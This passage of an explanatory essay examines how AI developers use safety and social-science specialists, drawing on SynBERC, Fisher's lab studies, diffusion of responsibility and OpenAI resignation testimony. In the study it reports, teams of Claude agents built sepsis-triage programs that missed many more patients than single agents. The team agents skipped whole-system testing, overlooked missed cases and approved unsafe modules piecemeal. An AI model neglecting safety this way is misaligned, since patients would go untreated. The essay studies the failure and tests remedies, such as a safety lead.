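Interviews also cannot establish whether companies with responsible-AI staff cause less harm, or which of the three arrangements works best. In Deng and colleagues' 2026 review, 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Surveys can mislead too. Ali and colleagues cite one in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. An auditor with one unimplemented recommendation out of fifty would be included, so the figure does not show that companies ignored 80% of the recommendations.

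A company could collect better evidence from its own records. For each product, it could note when a specialist first heard of a design choice, what she recommended, what the team changed and what went wrong later. It could also embed specialists in teams one after another, in random order, and compare the teams that have a specialist with those still waiting for one.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

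Biologists tried such arrangements before AI companies did. The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), a group of American universities led from Berkeley, started in 2006 with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Its "human practices" research programme brought in social scientists led by the anthropologist Paul Rabinow. He wanted his group to help shape the research itself, whereas earlier ethics programmes had mostly studied the consequences of research that scientists had already designed.

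The collaboration broke down within about five years, and by 2011 Rabinow no longer led the programme. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett blamed the biologists' indifference and an imbalance of power. The biologists could succeed in their careers without working with the social scientists, who could not make them cooperate. The centre's leaders and the funder's reviewers, however, wanted practical results, such as help with safety and security, and thought the group had delivered too little.

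Engineers may be right that a specialist is of no use to them, and she may be right that they don't listen, if nobody agreed in advance on what she would produce and what they would do with it. A psychologist who joins an AI team "to provide a human perspective" could end up in the same position. If her job were to design a test for emotional dependence before the launch, she would at least know what her colleagues expect.

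The policy researcher Erik Fisher reported better results with a narrower task. His Socio-Technical Integration Research project placed doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities in about 20 laboratories, usually for about 12 weeks each. The students regularly asked scientists about the options, considerations and possible outcomes of a decision they were making. In an earlier study at an American nanotechnology laboratory, Fisher reported that such conversations had led a graduate student to try a less hazardous catalyst for making carbon nanotubes.

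The visitors in Fisher's studies asked about one decision at a time and left the scientists in charge. This probably made cooperation easier than at SynBERC, but it also kept the changes small. The laboratories had agreed to take part, and the researchers who asked the questions also recorded the effects. The studies are decent evidence that an outsider's questions can change technical choices, but they did not measure whether the changes prevented harm. For an AI developer, they support bringing in a specialist while engineers are still choosing between options.

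### When everyone is responsible

When several people know about a risk, each may leave it to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard someone apparently having a seizure over an intercom. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who believed nobody else was listening sought help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear it too.

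If five listeners each had a 31% chance of seeking help, and acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. A person listening alone would be almost equally likely to seek help, so the four extra listeners would not make help more likely. A developer can lose the benefit of having several specialists in the same way if it sends a safety report to an engineer, a lawyer and a policy adviser without saying who has to act on it.

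In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in AI agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sometimes one agent did the whole job, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 had sepsis, every program had to exceed the budget or leave patients with sepsis untreated.

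With three of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by a team's program was 35 to 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. With the other two, the gap was 5 points or less. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. The table shows how much each change improved on an ordinary team, averaged over the five models.

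| Compared with an ordinary team | Sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Recommended articles free of misinformation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

One of the eight programmers served as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. A separate document described what the finished system had to do to be safe. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable way to close the gap. The lead alone worked well on the sepsis task, though not with every model, and its gain on the news task was not statistically significant. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably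 close the gap, nor did having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis result but a weak one for the news result.

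A higher safety score did not always mean a better decision, because a program that treated every patient would have caught every case, but at enormous cost. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent as their standard for a sensible compromise. Their results show how to make a team behave more like that agent, but not whether the agent struck the right balance.

### How far the result applies to people

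A developer that builds software with teams of Claude agents can use these findings directly, but they are much weaker evidence about human teams. The agents kept closely to their assigned tasks, partly because they were trained to follow instructions. A human programmer might mention a worrying result in casual conversation, or hide it to protect a promotion. Each team also ran on copies of one model, so the study provides no evidence about mixing disciplines.

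The reviewers' failure is still a useful warning for companies that rely on a separate policy team. An agent that reviewed one module at a time could approve every piece of a system that was dangerous as a whole. Human reviewers could do the same if each saw only the privacy form, the security test or the legal summary. A company could easily test a version of the safety lead with people by letting one named specialist run the complete system and order changes to any part of it.

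Giving someone the title of safety lead would probably achieve little by itself. Several people in the interview studies were already the only ones on their teams who felt responsible for fairness, and they said their colleagues left the work to them. Unlike the agents' safety lead, they lacked the power to change what they found. Naming a lead could also make things worse if everyone else stops looking for problems.

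### Testimony from OpenAI

A safety team needs resources as well as authority. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, which was meant to prevent future AI from disempowering or destroying humanity. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported that the team received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, at most a tenth of what it was promised.

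David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years. In an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

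Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which takes its quotations from TechCrunch, adds that he pointed to the break-in at Hugging Face. He wanted releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", as quoted in Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

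Robinson had seen a dozen launches from the inside, and his complaint about deadlines matches what staff at other companies had told researchers years earlier. But this is one person's judgement of a culture, from someone unhappy enough to leave, and it does not establish how often OpenAI ignored a specific warning. The company had also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra only the month before, which suggests that launches do not always come first. OpenAI's reply is too general to settle the matter. Even if its practices are improving, the dangers of its systems could be growing faster.

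Trial and error also has some value, since users find faults that no team would have thought to look for. It is a reasonable way to learn about failures that a company can quickly reverse, such as a chatbot's excessive flattery, but a poor way to learn about break-ins. If Robinson is right that the main shortage is time before each launch, hiring specialists from more disciplines would do little good unless OpenAI also gave them longer to work.
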